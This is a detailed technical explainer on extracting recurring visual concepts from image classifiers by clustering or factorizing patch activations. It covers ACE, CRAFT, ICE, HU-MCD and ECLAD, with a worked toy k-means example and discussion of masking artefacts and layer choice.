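# Finding recurring visual concepts in image models by clustering or factorizing patch activations

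## What the method looks for and the matrix it works on

Concept extraction identifies the visual patterns a trained image model responds to, without the analyst having to specify them beforehand. The analyst feeds many images through the model, records the numbers the model computes internally for each piece of each image, and looks for regularities in the resulting table. A regularity that appears in pieces of many images counts as a concept. The analyst then tries to name the concept by looking at the image pieces in which it is strongest, which may show wheels, fur or nothing in particular. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), the method from which most later work descends.

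### Layers, channels and activations

An image classifier turns the pixel values of an image into one score per class, such as "zebra" or "police van". It does this through a series of operations called layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. In a convolutional network, the type of model that ACE and its first successors analysed, a layer applies the same set of pattern detectors at every position of a grid over the image. Each detector is called a channel, and the number it produces at a given position is called an activation, which is high where the detector's pattern is present.

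*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article in the online journal Distill, presents a layer's output as a cube. Two axes give the position in the image and the third gives the channel. Each position has a list of numbers, one per channel, that describes that part of the image. In GoogLeNet, the classifier that the article studies, early layers respond to edges and later ones to more complicated shapes and object parts, such as the floppy ears of a labrador.

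A patch is any piece of an image whose activations the analyst records. It can be a grid position, a rectangular crop, or a segment that follows the outlines in the picture. The analyst sends each crop or segment through the model by itself. Vision transformers, a newer type of model, divide the image into small squares and compute a list of numbers for each, and these squares are patches too.

Choosing a layer cuts the classifier f in two. The first part, g, turns an image x into activations, and the second part, h, turns those activations into class scores, so that f(x) = h(g(x)). Both halves have a use. The analyst needs g to fill the table of activations, and needs h to find out whether a pattern in the table has any effect on the scores: change the activations, run h again, and see what happens. (The letters vary between papers. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, use them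 as here, while Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, swap g and h.)

Many layers end with an operation called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Activations after a ReLU are therefore zero or positive, and some extraction methods depend on that.

The method looks for patterns across channels instead of reading the channels one by one. There are often hundreds of channels, too many to look through for every image, and a single channel seldom stands for a single thing. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) use the first ten layers of an image classifier as their example of g and point out that each coordinate of its output typically combines many features that a person would keep apart.

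### What heatmaps and named concepts leave out

The usual explanation of a classifier's output is a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which colours the regions of an image by their estimated contribution to the prediction. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) reports that heatmaps are still the most prevalent way of presenting explanations that point to image regions. The CRAFT paper objects that heatmaps "show where the model looks but not what it sees". In its example, ResNet50, a standard classifier, labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". A heatmap marks the pixels that mattered but doesn't explain the mistake. CRAFT, which extracts concepts by a form of matrix factorization, finds two influential concepts in the picture: dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and the ski pants that people wear to clear snow from a driveway. The researchers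 named these concepts by interpreting example patches, so the explanation is only plausible, but it does describe the content of the image.

A heatmap also covers only one picture. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) ask what one could conclude from two cat pictures whose heatmaps highlight the ears to different degrees. Someone who wants to know how much ears matter for "cat" in general has to inspect the pictures by eye.

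The same researchers tested whether people read heatmaps correctly. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the caption matched the photograph. They then tested the networks on images without captions to see whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers looked at heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. They correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The experiment was artificial and covered only two heatmap methods, so it doesn't establish an error rate for heatmaps in general, but it does show that an explanation can look clear to people while telling them almost nothing.

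Kim and colleagues proposed a way to test concepts that an analyst names. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", the analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through g, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept vector for "striped". The analyst then measures how the zebra score changes as activations move in that direction. The result applies to the whole class, not just one picture.

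The drawback is that somebody has to supply examples for every concept. This is not much work for a single concept, since about 30 pictures from a search engine were enough to find that arms matter to the class "dumbbell". The more serious problem is that the test can only confirm or reject concepts that somebody thought to test. When Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on a classifier called Inception-V3, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They then looked through 50 training images of the class and found a jersey in 48. An analyst listing concepts to test would surely have included the ball, but might well have left out the jersey. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) raise the objection more generally, asking how anyone can determine in advance which concepts a trained model encodes.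 They instead extract the concepts first and select among them afterwards.

### Three requirements for a concept

If nobody names the concepts beforehand, something else has to separate a good concept from an arbitrary heap of patches. Ghorbani and colleagues remark that a precise definition is hard to give, and list three properties that the concepts in an explanation should have:

- **Meaningfulness.** An example of the concept means something by itself, and different people give it similar meanings. A single pixel fails here, while a group of pixels that shows a texture or part of an object can pass.
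- **Coherency.** Examples of one concept look alike, and they look different from examples of other concepts. Patches of black and white stripes all have black and white stripes.
- **Importance.** The presence of the concept is necessary for the correct prediction of images in the class.

The first two depend on human judgment and the third depends on the model, so a set of patches can look coherent to people and still have no effect on the class score. The CRAFT paper warns that concepts that make sense to people need not be the ones a model uses to classify.

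Importance is also the easiest property to misread. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate it by saying that the object to be predicted is necessary while the background colour is not, which is true of a well-behaved classifier. But if a model relies on the background, then the background is important in the sense an analyst should care about, even if it is irrelevant to what the picture shows. The jerseys are close to such a case.

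The ACE researchers describe the three properties as a starting point, not a complete list. The list doesn't require that the concepts together account for the model's predictions, or that a second run find the same concepts, and both omissions turned out to matter a good deal.

### The activation matrix and its two factors

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes how to flatten a layer's activation cube into a table. If the layer has a 7 by 7 grid and 512 channels, the table has 49 rows, one per position, and 512 columns, one per channel. The article then factorizes each image's table separately into a small number of groups, and groups computed on one image would not work well on another. Concept extraction stacks the rows from many images before looking for patterns, so it can find patterns that recur across images instead of ones peculiar to a single image. A hundred images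 give 4,900 rows.

The stacked table is the activation matrix A, with one row per patch and one column per channel. The aim is to describe it with far fewer ingredients than it has rows:

A ≈ ZD

Each row of the dictionary D is a concept vector, as long as a row of A. Z holds the codes, with one row per patch and one column per concept, and each entry gives the amount of that concept in that patch. A patch's activations are approximately the sum of the concept vectors, each multiplied by the patch's code for that concept. The method looks for the Z and D that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and those of ZD.

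That requirement alone does not determine a unique Z and D. Doubling every number in one concept vector and halving the matching column of Z leaves the product ZD unchanged. This change is harmless because the vector keeps its direction. But for any invertible square matrix M with one row per concept, the dictionary MD with codes ZM⁻¹ reconstructs A exactly as well as D with Z, even though its concept vectors may be thorough mixtures of the old ones. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) concludes that an analyst cannot use a small reconstruction error to identify the meaningful dictionary.

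Extra conditions on Z and D have to narrow the choice, and these conditions are where the methods differ. The 2023 paper by Fel and colleagues lines up four of them:

| Method | Condition | What it means for a patch |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering (used in ACE) | each row of Z has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | it belongs to exactly one concept |
| Principal component analysis | the concept vectors have length one and stand at right angles to each other | it mixes all concepts, some with negative amounts |
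| Non-negative matrix factorization (used in CRAFT) | Z and D have no negative entries | it is a sum of parts, with nothing subtracted |
| Sparse autoencoder | a small network computes Z from A, and each row of Z has few non-zero entries | it contains a few concepts out of a large dictionary |

Rocchi and colleagues add archetypal analysis to the list, which requires each concept vector to be a weighted average of activations in A. They also state that the codes are nonnegative in all of these methods. This is wrong for principal component analysis, which doesn't constrain their signs.

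A condition of this kind is a guess about how the model builds its activations, and the guess can be wrong. All the methods in the table assume that each concept corresponds to a single direction, given by one row of D. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. It keeps the formula but groups the rows of D into blocks, so that a concept is a small space in which a patch can take different positions. In a post about the same work, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun give the example of an arch: one end of the space corresponds to the foot of the arch and the other to its top, with a smooth transition between them. They applied the method to the vision model DINOv3, allowing each block up to 16 dimensions, and found that concepts typically used two to four. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), which analyzes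 a DINO model with a dictionary of about 32,000 entries, also proposes regions instead of directions, on evidence it calls preliminary. If these researchers are right, A ≈ ZD still holds, but a single row of D may represent only part of a concept.

### A matrix small enough to work by hand

Real activation matrices have thousands of rows and hundreds of columns. The following one has six patches, which we can imagine as coming from six different photographs, and three channels:

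| Patch | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| e | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| f | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Comparing whole rows is a better way to find the patterns that recur in A than looking at channel 3 alone, which is above zero in all six patches. Are a and b two patterns, or one pattern at two strengths? Does e need a pattern of its own? How few rows can D have if ZD must equal A exactly? The answers depend on the method, because one that must put each patch in a single group will not give the same answer as one that can add patterns together.

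### The order of work

ACE cuts up images, groups the pieces and scores the groups. With the checks that later researchers added, a full analysis has six steps, each of which answers a different question.

1. Choose the images, the patches and the layer. Which inputs, and which stage of the model's computation, will the findings cover?
2. Compute A and extract the concepts from it. Which patterns recur?
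3. Score each concept's effect on the class scores, for instance with the TCAV score, the share of a class's images whose score would rise if their activations moved slightly towards the concept. Which of the patterns make a difference to the predictions?
4. Put the concepts in place of the original activations, or remove them, and run h again. Do the concepts together account for what the model does?
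5. Repeat the extraction from a different random start or on different images. Would somebody else have found the same concepts?
6. Show the example patches to people who had no part in the analysis. Do they recognise the same thing in them, and does it help them predict what the model will do with a new image?

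## Choosing the images, the patches and the layer

Each row of the activation matrix A represents one patch of one image at one layer of the model. Extraction can only find patterns in these rows, so the choice of images, patches and layer limits what any later step can discover. A poor choice can also create patterns unrelated to the images.

### One class or the whole dataset

ACE explains one class at a time. Ghorbani and colleagues applied it to 100 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and drew 50 training images at random for each. They suggest that 50 were enough, possibly because the concepts appear so often in images of their class. But a rarer pattern, present in one image out of 25, would have only about two examples, too few to call it a recurring concept.

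Photographs of police vans alone can show that tyres recur in them, but not whether the model uses the same pattern for every other vehicle. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) therefore takes patches from the training images of all classes and extracts one shared list of concepts. For each concept, it finds the 10% of patches in which the concept is strongest and computes the share that comes from the concept's main class. A share near one means that the concept is specific to that class. The drawback is that the paper considers only 6 to 16 concepts for the whole dataset, so the list may leave out a pattern confined to one class.

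In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues let the analyst apply their method, HU-MCD, to either one class or the whole training set. Their experiments used 400 images from each of ten ImageNet classes, eight times as many per class as ACE.

An analyst who studies a single class still has to decide which images belong to it. ACE selects images by their dataset label. CRAFT collects every image that the model assigns to the class, correctly or not. Fel and colleagues argue that the aim is to understand the model, not how people labelled the data, and that an analyst who keeps only correctly classified images may miss biases and failures. For example, CRAFT's set for "shovel" would include the image of the astronaut that ResNet50 labels "shovel", which selection by dataset label would exclude.

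Selecting images by the model's prediction also leaves a gap, because it omits the shovels that the model fails to recognise. If the model classifies some of them as brooms, they are in the set for "broom", and the analyst has to look there to find out why they were misclassified.

### Superpixels, grey filling and stretching

ACE segments images with SLIC, which groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into small regions called superpixels. It segments each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the larger segments can capture objects and the smaller ones parts and textures. Fifty images per class yield 7,250 segments. Ghorbani and colleagues chose SLIC because it is fast and works at any resolution, whereas most neural segmentation methods of the time were slower and worked at only one resolution. They accept that some superpixels will be meaningless and others will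 mix several textures or objects.

Segments have irregular outlines, but Inception-V3 accepts only rectangular images of a fixed size. To pass a segment through the model by itself, ACE fills the space around it with grey (a pixel value of 117.5, which the network treats as zero) and stretches the segment to the input size without preserving its proportions.

A convolutional network processes a grey fill like any other image content. If a segment has brightness 60 and the fill to its right has brightness 117.5, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour outputs 0 within each area and 57.5 at the boundary. The filter thus responds strongly to an edge that was not in the photograph, and later layers build on that response. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) shows such artificial edges in the early activations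 of ResNet50. The grey area itself also produces non-zero activations after a few layers.

The outline of the filled area can carry information too, since greying out a pair of sunglasses along their exact outline leaves a hole shaped like sunglasses. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi masked the object in each image, then cut the same mask into four quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which covers the same amount of the image but breaks up the outline. For sunglasses and obelisks, ResNet50 lost far less accuracy with a black or grey object mask than its results with a more careful masking method would suggest, which indicates that it was classifying these images partly by the shape of the hole.

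Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) give a more extreme example in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out small squares scattered over a photograph of a flatworm, and ResNet50 classified the result as a crossword puzzle. Across many images, its predictions were largely unrelated to the original content by the time a quarter of the image was removed. This suggests that concept extraction could group two segments because their outlines against the grey are alike, even if one shows asphalt and the other fur.

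These experiments measured predictions on partly masked images, whereas ACE keeps one segment, enlarges it and compares activations. Fel and colleagues show examples of odd ACE concepts that they attribute to the filling, but they make the comparison by eye. The evidence shows that grey filling can distort activations a good deal, but it doesn't show what share of ACE's concepts the filling spoils.

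Stretching allowed ACE to group two car windows as the same concept even though one was twice as large as the other. But it also widens narrow strips and enlarges small pieces of road to fill the frame, at a scale that may have been rare in the network's training images. Ghorbani and colleagues found that stretching works well enough in practice, but noted that their similarity measure suits classifiers that are robust to changes of scale and proportion.

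### Segments without a fill colour

HU-MCD also uses segments, but it obtains them and passes them through the network differently. The segments come from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a neural network trained on outlines that people drew or checked. For each image, HU-MCD takes the finest division that SAM offers and ignores segments that cover less than 1% of the picture. The segments tend to follow whole objects and recognisable parts, which makes them easier to name than superpixels.

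SAM learned what counts as a segment from people, so the candidate concepts may leave out patterns that matter to the classifier but that nobody would outline, such as a faint texture running across several objects.

To avoid grey filling, Grobrügge and colleagues adapt a technique called layer masking, which Balasubramanian and Feizi designed for convolutional networks. The network receives the whole image together with a mask that marks the segment, and every layer handles both:

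1. Set everything outside the mask to zero, then fill a narrow band around the segment with the average of the neighbouring visible values. The band is as wide as the layer's filter, so the filter meets no sudden jump at the boundary.
2. Apply the layer as usual.
3. Update the mask. A position in the output counts as visible if at least one of the inputs it depends on was visible.
4. Where the network finally averages over all positions, divide by the visible fraction, so that a small segment doesn't produce small activations merely because it is small.

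In the numerical example above, the band would have brightness 60 instead of 117.5, and the filter would give 0 at the boundary. The segment also keeps its original size and position, so it doesn't need stretching.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested layer masking by removing randomly chosen SLIC superpixels and measuring ResNet50's accuracy as they removed more of the image. Averaged over the whole range of removal, accuracy was 0.54 with layer masking and 0.42 with grey fill. When they removed small square patches instead, the figures were 0.58 and 0.24. They also considered training networks on images with grey gaps. Such a network is much less affected by grey gaps, but for some classes it still uses the outline of the gap.

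HU-MCD had to modify layer masking because SAM's outlines follow objects so closely that the averaging in the first step can destroy the shape. A cut-out car tyre, for example, might become a uniform patch. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore apply the mask only after the first convolution has processed the unmasked image. In ResNet50 the first filter covers 7 by 7 pixels, so a position on the boundary takes in about three pixels of real context beyond it. For a segment that covers more than a quarter of the image, which is often background, they shrink the mask by the width of the filter. Otherwise the inner edge of the background would reveal the outline of the object in front of it.

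They call this a pragmatic strategy and admit that it has flaws. The analyst wants to keep the outline of a tyre but hide the outline of a frog-shaped hole in a leafy background, and a threshold of 25% only roughly separates the two. Their comparison with ACE also changes the segmentation, masking and clustering together, so we can't tell from HU-MCD's better results how much the masking contributed.

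### Crops

CRAFT avoids irregular outlines by taking random rectangular crops, so it needs no fill. It resizes each crop to the input size and averages the crop's activations over the grid, which gives one row of A per crop. Fel and colleagues point out that current classifiers already see many crops during training, because training procedures routinely crop and recombine images to make a network more robust. *Beyond Heatmaps* follows CRAFT but takes its crops at regular intervals rather than at random, which covers every image evenly.

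A rectangular crop around a dog's ear may contain as much sofa as ear, and averaging blends the two into one row. Clustering assigns this mixed row to one cluster, while a method that represents a row as a sum of parts may separate the ear from the sofa. Crops also have the same scale problem as ACE's segments, because resizing makes a small detail fill the frame.

Learning concepts from crops and then looking for them in full images, as CRAFT does, can also cause problems, because the activations of a simple crop may not resemble those of a complete scene. *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (2026), a study of how vision-language models recognise artistic style, found the two distributions of activations too different to compare directly. It extracted concepts from crops and from whole paintings separately, then linked them by counting how often they occurred in the same images. For example,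 a crop concept that occurs in 60% of the images containing a given whole-image concept, but in only 10% of all images, is six times as frequent there as expected, so it ranks high as a component of that whole-image concept. Paintings are an unusual case, but an analyst working with photographs can still check for the problem by comparing how well the dictionary reconstructs full images and crops.

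### Grid positions and the grass objection

A convolutional network already divides the image into a grid, and the analyst can use the grid cells as patches. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE, a method that does this. Each image goes through the network once, whole and unaltered, so no patches have to be filled or stretched. The activations at each position of the chosen layer form one row of A. With a 7 by 7 grid, 50 images give 2,450 rows from 50 passes through the network, whereas ACE needs a separate pass for each of its 7,250 segments.

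The disadvantage is that the patch is poorly defined. Each position corresponds to a square of the image, but its activations depend on a larger area, called its receptive field, which can extend far beyond the square in late layers. Highlighting only the square may therefore show people the wrong region. The squares also ignore the outlines of objects, and Grobrügge and colleagues complain that the resulting heatmaps are blocky and ambiguous.

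Fel and colleagues also object that ICE works at the level of convolutional kernels and so finds localized concepts. For example, grass at the bottom of an image becomes a different concept from grass at the top. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), whose method *FACE* is based on CRAFT, repeat the criticism that ICE discovers "localized concepts only".

The objection fails because of how ICE arranges its table. For n images, a grid of height h and width w, and c channels, A has n × h × w rows and c columns. Each row holds the channel values at one position but doesn't record where that position is. Suppose grass produces the values (3, 0, 1) both at the top and at the bottom. The table then contains two identical rows, and any combination of concept vectors fits both equally well. Shuffling the rows of A would change neither the dictionary nor the quality of the fit. *A Unifying Framework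 of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes ICE in the same way, with one dictionary for all positions and one code per concept at each position.

The criticism would be correct if ICE used one row per image and h × w × c columns, but it doesn't. In that arrangement, grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom would fill different columns, so a concept vector for one would not match the other.

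The network itself can still separate the two kinds of grass. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so identical surroundings give identical values away from the image border, but in photographs the surroundings differ. Grass near the top is usually further from the camera, so its texture is finer and its receptive field may include some sky. If extraction separates it from the grass in the foreground, that reflects a real difference in the activations, which CRAFT's crops could also show.

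### Transformer tokens

Transformers offer a similar shortcut because they represent each patch, or square of the image, as a token, a list of numbers that can serve as a row. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) uses a version of DINOv2 that divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 16 by 16 grid, giving 256 rows of 768 numbers per image. The paper leaves out the class token, which summarises the whole image, and the register tokens, which correspond to no particular part of it. It also links each patch to those within two steps on the grid to test whether neighbourhood information, which a plain activation matrix discards, improves the concepts.

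Patch tokens contain finer distinctions than the class token, which summarizes the whole image, so clustering them will probably require a longer list of concepts. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) clustered both and chose 1,000 clusters for patch tokens but 50 for class tokens.

The grass objection is stronger here than it was against ICE. A transformer adds position information to each token before the first layer, so tokens from the top and bottom of the image can differ even where the pixels are identical. *VisualScratchpad* (2026), which extracted concepts from several layers of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, reports that early layers capture position, among other things. Each token also exchanges information with all the others as it passes through the layers, so by the end the token for a patch of grass may contain information about the cow standing on it.

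Transformers let the analyst isolate a segment of any shape without choosing a fill colour. They process a set of tokens instead of a continuous picture, so the analyst can simply delete the tokens outside the segment. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer treated this way kept its original prediction or moved to a related class, whereas ResNet50 had switched to predicting crosswords and mazes.

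### Which layer

Early layers of a convolutional network respond to colours and textures largely because each unit depends on only a small area of the image. With 3 by 3 filters, a unit in the first layer depends on an area of 3 by 3 pixels, and a unit in the second depends on 5 by 5. The area grows with every layer, and each layer can combine what the previous one detected, until some channels respond to wheels or faces.

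Something similar happens in transformers, although their tokens can exchange information from the first layer. *VisualScratchpad* compared six of the 24 layers of its CLIP model. The concepts were mostly colours and simple textures in the early layers, objects in the middle layers and whole scenes in the late layers. The paper used layer 18, counting from zero, for its case studies because the concepts there matched objects best.

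Ghorbani and colleagues compared the distances between segments in several layers of Inception-V3 and chose "mixed_8", a layer near the end of the network but before its last blocks. They considered it the best compromise between layers that match textures well and layers that match objects well. They reported no measurement of this compromise, so "mixed_8" is a reasonable starting point for Inception-V3 but offers little guidance on the right depth in another model.

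In ICE, Zhang and colleagues use the last convolutional layer, where the activations are most relevant to the prediction. In many classifiers, only an average over positions and a weighted sum follow this layer. If v is a concept vector and w holds the weights for a class, then adding one unit of v to the averaged activations changes the class score by v · w in every image. At an earlier layer, the effect would vary from image to image, and the analyst would have to estimate an average. Zhang and colleagues chose the last layer for this reason, and because they expected late layers to hold more meaningful concepts. HU-MCD's importance scores also require that only linear operations follow the chosen layer.

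Once a classifier has recognised the class, it doesn't have to keep different parts of an object apart. Its last layer must let a linear function separate the classes, and training tends to draw the activations of images from the same class together. Researchers call the extreme form of this neural collapse. A canopy and a harness may have clearly different activations halfway through the network but both end up close to a general "parachute" direction. Fel and colleagues blame this merging for some of the incoherent concepts that a fixed layer produces. CRAFT therefore breaks an unclear concept down again at an earlier layer.

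The layer that gives the neatest importance scores may give the least distinct concepts. Bhusal and colleagues accept this trade-off and use the layer just before the classifier's output, partly for comparability with earlier work and partly to get class-level concepts. A somewhat earlier layer is probably better for an analyst interested in parts or textures, although the scores then take more work.

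The effect of changing the layer depends on the type of patch. With crops and segments, the analyst chooses how much of the image the network receives, and can study a large object at an early layer or a small one at a late layer. With grid positions, the layer determines both the kind of feature and the area of the image it depends on, so moving ICE to an earlier layer to find textures also makes the patches smaller.

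### Signs of a bad choice

Some failures are visible in the example patches. If nearly all the examples of a concept come from one photograph, the set of images was probably too small or the segments too fine. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a single photograph of a police van parked on grass. Its many grass segments resemble one another and form their own group, although grass has nothing to do with police vans in general.

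Near-duplicate concepts are harder to judge. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. The division may be too fine, or the network may represent the three surfaces differently. The ACE paper doesn't settle which. Repeating the extraction at a later layer would show whether the network merges them before making its prediction.

When a group has no recognisable theme, the cause could be bad segments, a layer at which several concepts have merged, or an error in the grouping. The group may also be valid, since patches that the network represents similarly need not look similar to people. Such groups never ranked among the five most important concepts in the 100 classes analysed with ACE, but they may still appear lower in the ranking. Concepts that consist only of colours and edges suggest that the layer is too close to the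 input. If every concept shows the entire object, the layer is probably too late or the patches too large.

Artefacts of grey filling may not be visible, because a group of segments with similar outlines can look coherent. The best test is to change the fill colour and see whether the segments still fall into the same groups. Jain and colleagues varied the fill colour for LIME, a method that scores regions of an image by switching them off in different combinations. Across eight fill colours, the regions LIME ranked highest for ResNet50 agreed barely more than randomly chosen regions would have.

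## Grouping patches by clustering

Clustering sorts the rows of the activation matrix A into groups of similar rows and treats each group as one concept. ACE does this with k-means, an algorithm that needs only the matrix and the number of groups, K. It starts from K provisional centres, often K of the rows themselves, and repeats two steps:

1. Assign every row to its nearest centre.
2. Move every centre to the average of the rows assigned to it.

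The algorithm measures the squared distance between a row and a centre by summing their squared differences across channels. Neither reassigning rows nor recomputing centres can increase the total of these squared distances, so the algorithm always reaches a point where no row changes group, and it stops there. The result is not always the best grouping. In the notation A ≈ ZD, the centres are the rows of D, and the total is the squared error of the approximation.

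### Two clusters in the toy matrix

Suppose we run k-means with K = 2 on the small matrix of six patches, starting from patches b and d. Patches a and e are closer to b, while c and f are closer to d. The centres move to (8/3, 1/3, 5/3) and (2/3, 2, 7/3). No patch changes group after that, so the algorithm stops.

| Patch | Activations | Squared distance to first centre | Squared distance to second centre | Group |
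|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 7.6 | first |
| b | (4, 0, 2) | 2.0 | 15.2 | first |
| c | (0, 1, 1) | 8.0 | 3.2 | second |
| d | (0, 3, 3) | 16.0 | 1.9 | second |
| e | (2, 1, 2) | 1.0 | 2.9 | first |
| f | (2, 2, 3) | 5.0 | 2.2 | second |

The squared distances from each patch to the centre of its group add up to 34/3, or about 11.3. None of the other 30 ways to divide the six patches into two groups gives a smaller total.

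But the grouping misdescribes two of the patches. The row for e is a plus c, and the row for f is a plus twice c, so each contains both patterns. K-means has to put each of them in one group, and f could easily have ended up in the other group. If the algorithm starts from e and c instead, it stops at {a, b, e, f} and {c, d}, with a total of 11.75.

Forcing each patch into a single cluster also distorts the centres. Patches a and b are zero in channel 2, but their centre is 1/3 there because the cluster includes e. Similarly, f raises the centre for c and d to 2/3 in channel 1, where both patches are zero.

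The main objection to clustering is that it assigns each patch to only one concept, even when the patch plainly shows two. A segment of a police van, for example, may include part of a window and part of the lettering below it. Increasing K doesn't solve the problem, because the new clusters may also collect mixtures. Ten patterns can form 45 different pairs, each in many proportions.

K-means can also separate patches that differ only in the strength of a pattern. Patch b has the same pattern as a at twice the strength. With K = 3, two groupings tie for the smallest error, and one of them isolates b while putting a together with c and e. Scaling every row to length one before clustering prevents this by making a and b identical, but it doesn't solve the problem of mixed patches.

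### ACE's settings

For each class, ACE runs k-means with K = 25 on the 7,250 segments from its 50 images, so the average cluster has 290. Ghorbani and colleagues then keep only the 40 segments nearest each centre. They drop clusters whose segments come from only one or a few images, as well as clusters with very few members. To balance the two criteria, they keep a cluster if it meets at least one of three rules:

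- **High frequency:** its segments come from more than half of the images, which means at least 26 of the 50.
- **Medium frequency and medium popularity:** its segments come from more than a quarter of the images (at least 13), and it has more segments than there are images (at least 51).
- **High popularity:** it has more than twice as many segments as there are images (at least 101).

The paper describes the trimming to 40 segments before these rules. If the steps ran in that order, no cluster could satisfy the second or third rule, since no trimmed cluster could have 51 segments. The rules must therefore refer to cluster sizes before trimming, and anyone reimplementing ACE needs to count the segments then.

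The third rule doesn't depend on how many images the segments come from. One photograph yields 145 overlapping segments, so two photographs filled mostly with grass could supply the required 101. The requirement that a cluster come from more than "a few" images should exclude this case, but the paper doesn't give a number.

Ghorbani and colleagues also tried DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions of points, and affinity propagation, which determines the number of clusters itself by selecting representative points. Affinity propagation typically produced 30 to 70 clusters, which they then had to merge with a second clustering step. They report that k-means followed by filtering gave the best results, but give no measurements for the comparison. Using 25 clusters worked for them, but another reasonable algorithm divided similar data much more finely.

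The example command in *ACE*, the code repository from Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019), analyses the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet at the layer "mixed4c". The paper's experiments used a different network and layer, so running the command unchanged doesn't reproduce them.

### Duplicates and discarded segments

K-means returns K groups whether or not the images contain K distinct patterns. If there are fewer patterns, it splits some of them, because an extra centre can only reduce the error. This may be why ACE separated wavy, calm and shiny ocean. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that scenes in nature may contain fewer concepts than scenes in a city, and propose tuning the settings for each class in future work.

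An analyst who suspects that two clusters are duplicates can calculate how much merging them would increase the total error. If the clusters have n₁ and n₂ members and the squared distance between their centres is s, the increase is s × n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂). In the toy matrix, merging the two groups would raise the error from 11.3 to 22.2, so they are clearly different. A very small increase for two ocean clusters would suggest that their activations are nearly the same at the chosen layer, though the small difference might still affect the prediction.

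ACE's filters discard far more segments than the term "outlier removal" suggests. Even if none of the 25 clusters is removed, ACE keeps at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments and drops at least 86%. Ghorbani and colleagues justify this by saying that a segment unlike the rest of its cluster either is meaningless or shows a concept too rare to form its own cluster. This can hardly be true of most of the segments, though it may be true of a few.

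Closeness to the centre is also a poor guide to which segments show a concept most clearly. If we keep only the two patches nearest the centre of each toy cluster, we lose b from the first and c from the second, which are pure examples of their patterns, and keep the mixed patches e and f. This happens because the mixed patches pull the centre towards themselves. They do the same in real clusters, though these are much larger and the effect may be weaker.

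Trimming makes sense for what ACE does next. People can look through 40 examples but not 290, and Ghorbani and colleagues note that the TCAV score works well with only 10 to 20 examples of a concept. But trimming becomes a problem when someone treats the surviving clusters as a full account of the class. Grobrügge and colleagues object that ACE doesn't measure how much information its filters remove.

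The rules for whole clusters can also remove rare patterns. A pattern found in six of the 50 images fails the first two rules, and it passes the third only if it has more than 100 segments. If the pattern is a watermark or a hospital's label on a scan, it may be the bias the analyst was looking for. An analyst checking a model for shortcuts should look through the rejected clusters before deleting them.

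### Clustering pixels across several layers

Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe (2022), in *ECLAD*, keep k-means but change what it groups. ECLAD clusters individual pixels, and describes each one by its activations at several layers instead of one. It extracts concepts as follows:

1. Run the whole image through the network and record the activations at a chosen set of early, middle and late layers.
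2. Enlarge each layer's grid to the size of the image, interpolating between neighbouring positions.
3. Join the enlarged grids, so that every pixel has one long row containing its values from all the chosen layers.
4. Cluster the rows from all images with minibatch k-means, a version of k-means that updates the centres from one small batch of data at a time.
5. Assign each pixel of an image to its nearest centre, which gives a mask showing where each concept is.

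ECLAD doesn't use superpixels, so it doesn't need grey filling or stretching. Extraction takes one pass through the network per image, compared with 145 in ACE. The analyst also doesn't have to choose a single layer, because a cluster can reflect both the fine texture at a pixel and the larger object around it.

The masks are useful when a classifier makes a mistake. Posada-Moreno and colleagues describe a network that inspects metal castings and rejects a part with unusually dark edges and a shiny patch elsewhere. An engineer might blame the edges when the shiny patch caused the rejection. If the network represents the two differently, ECLAD can mark each in the image, and the engineer can test which one affects the score.

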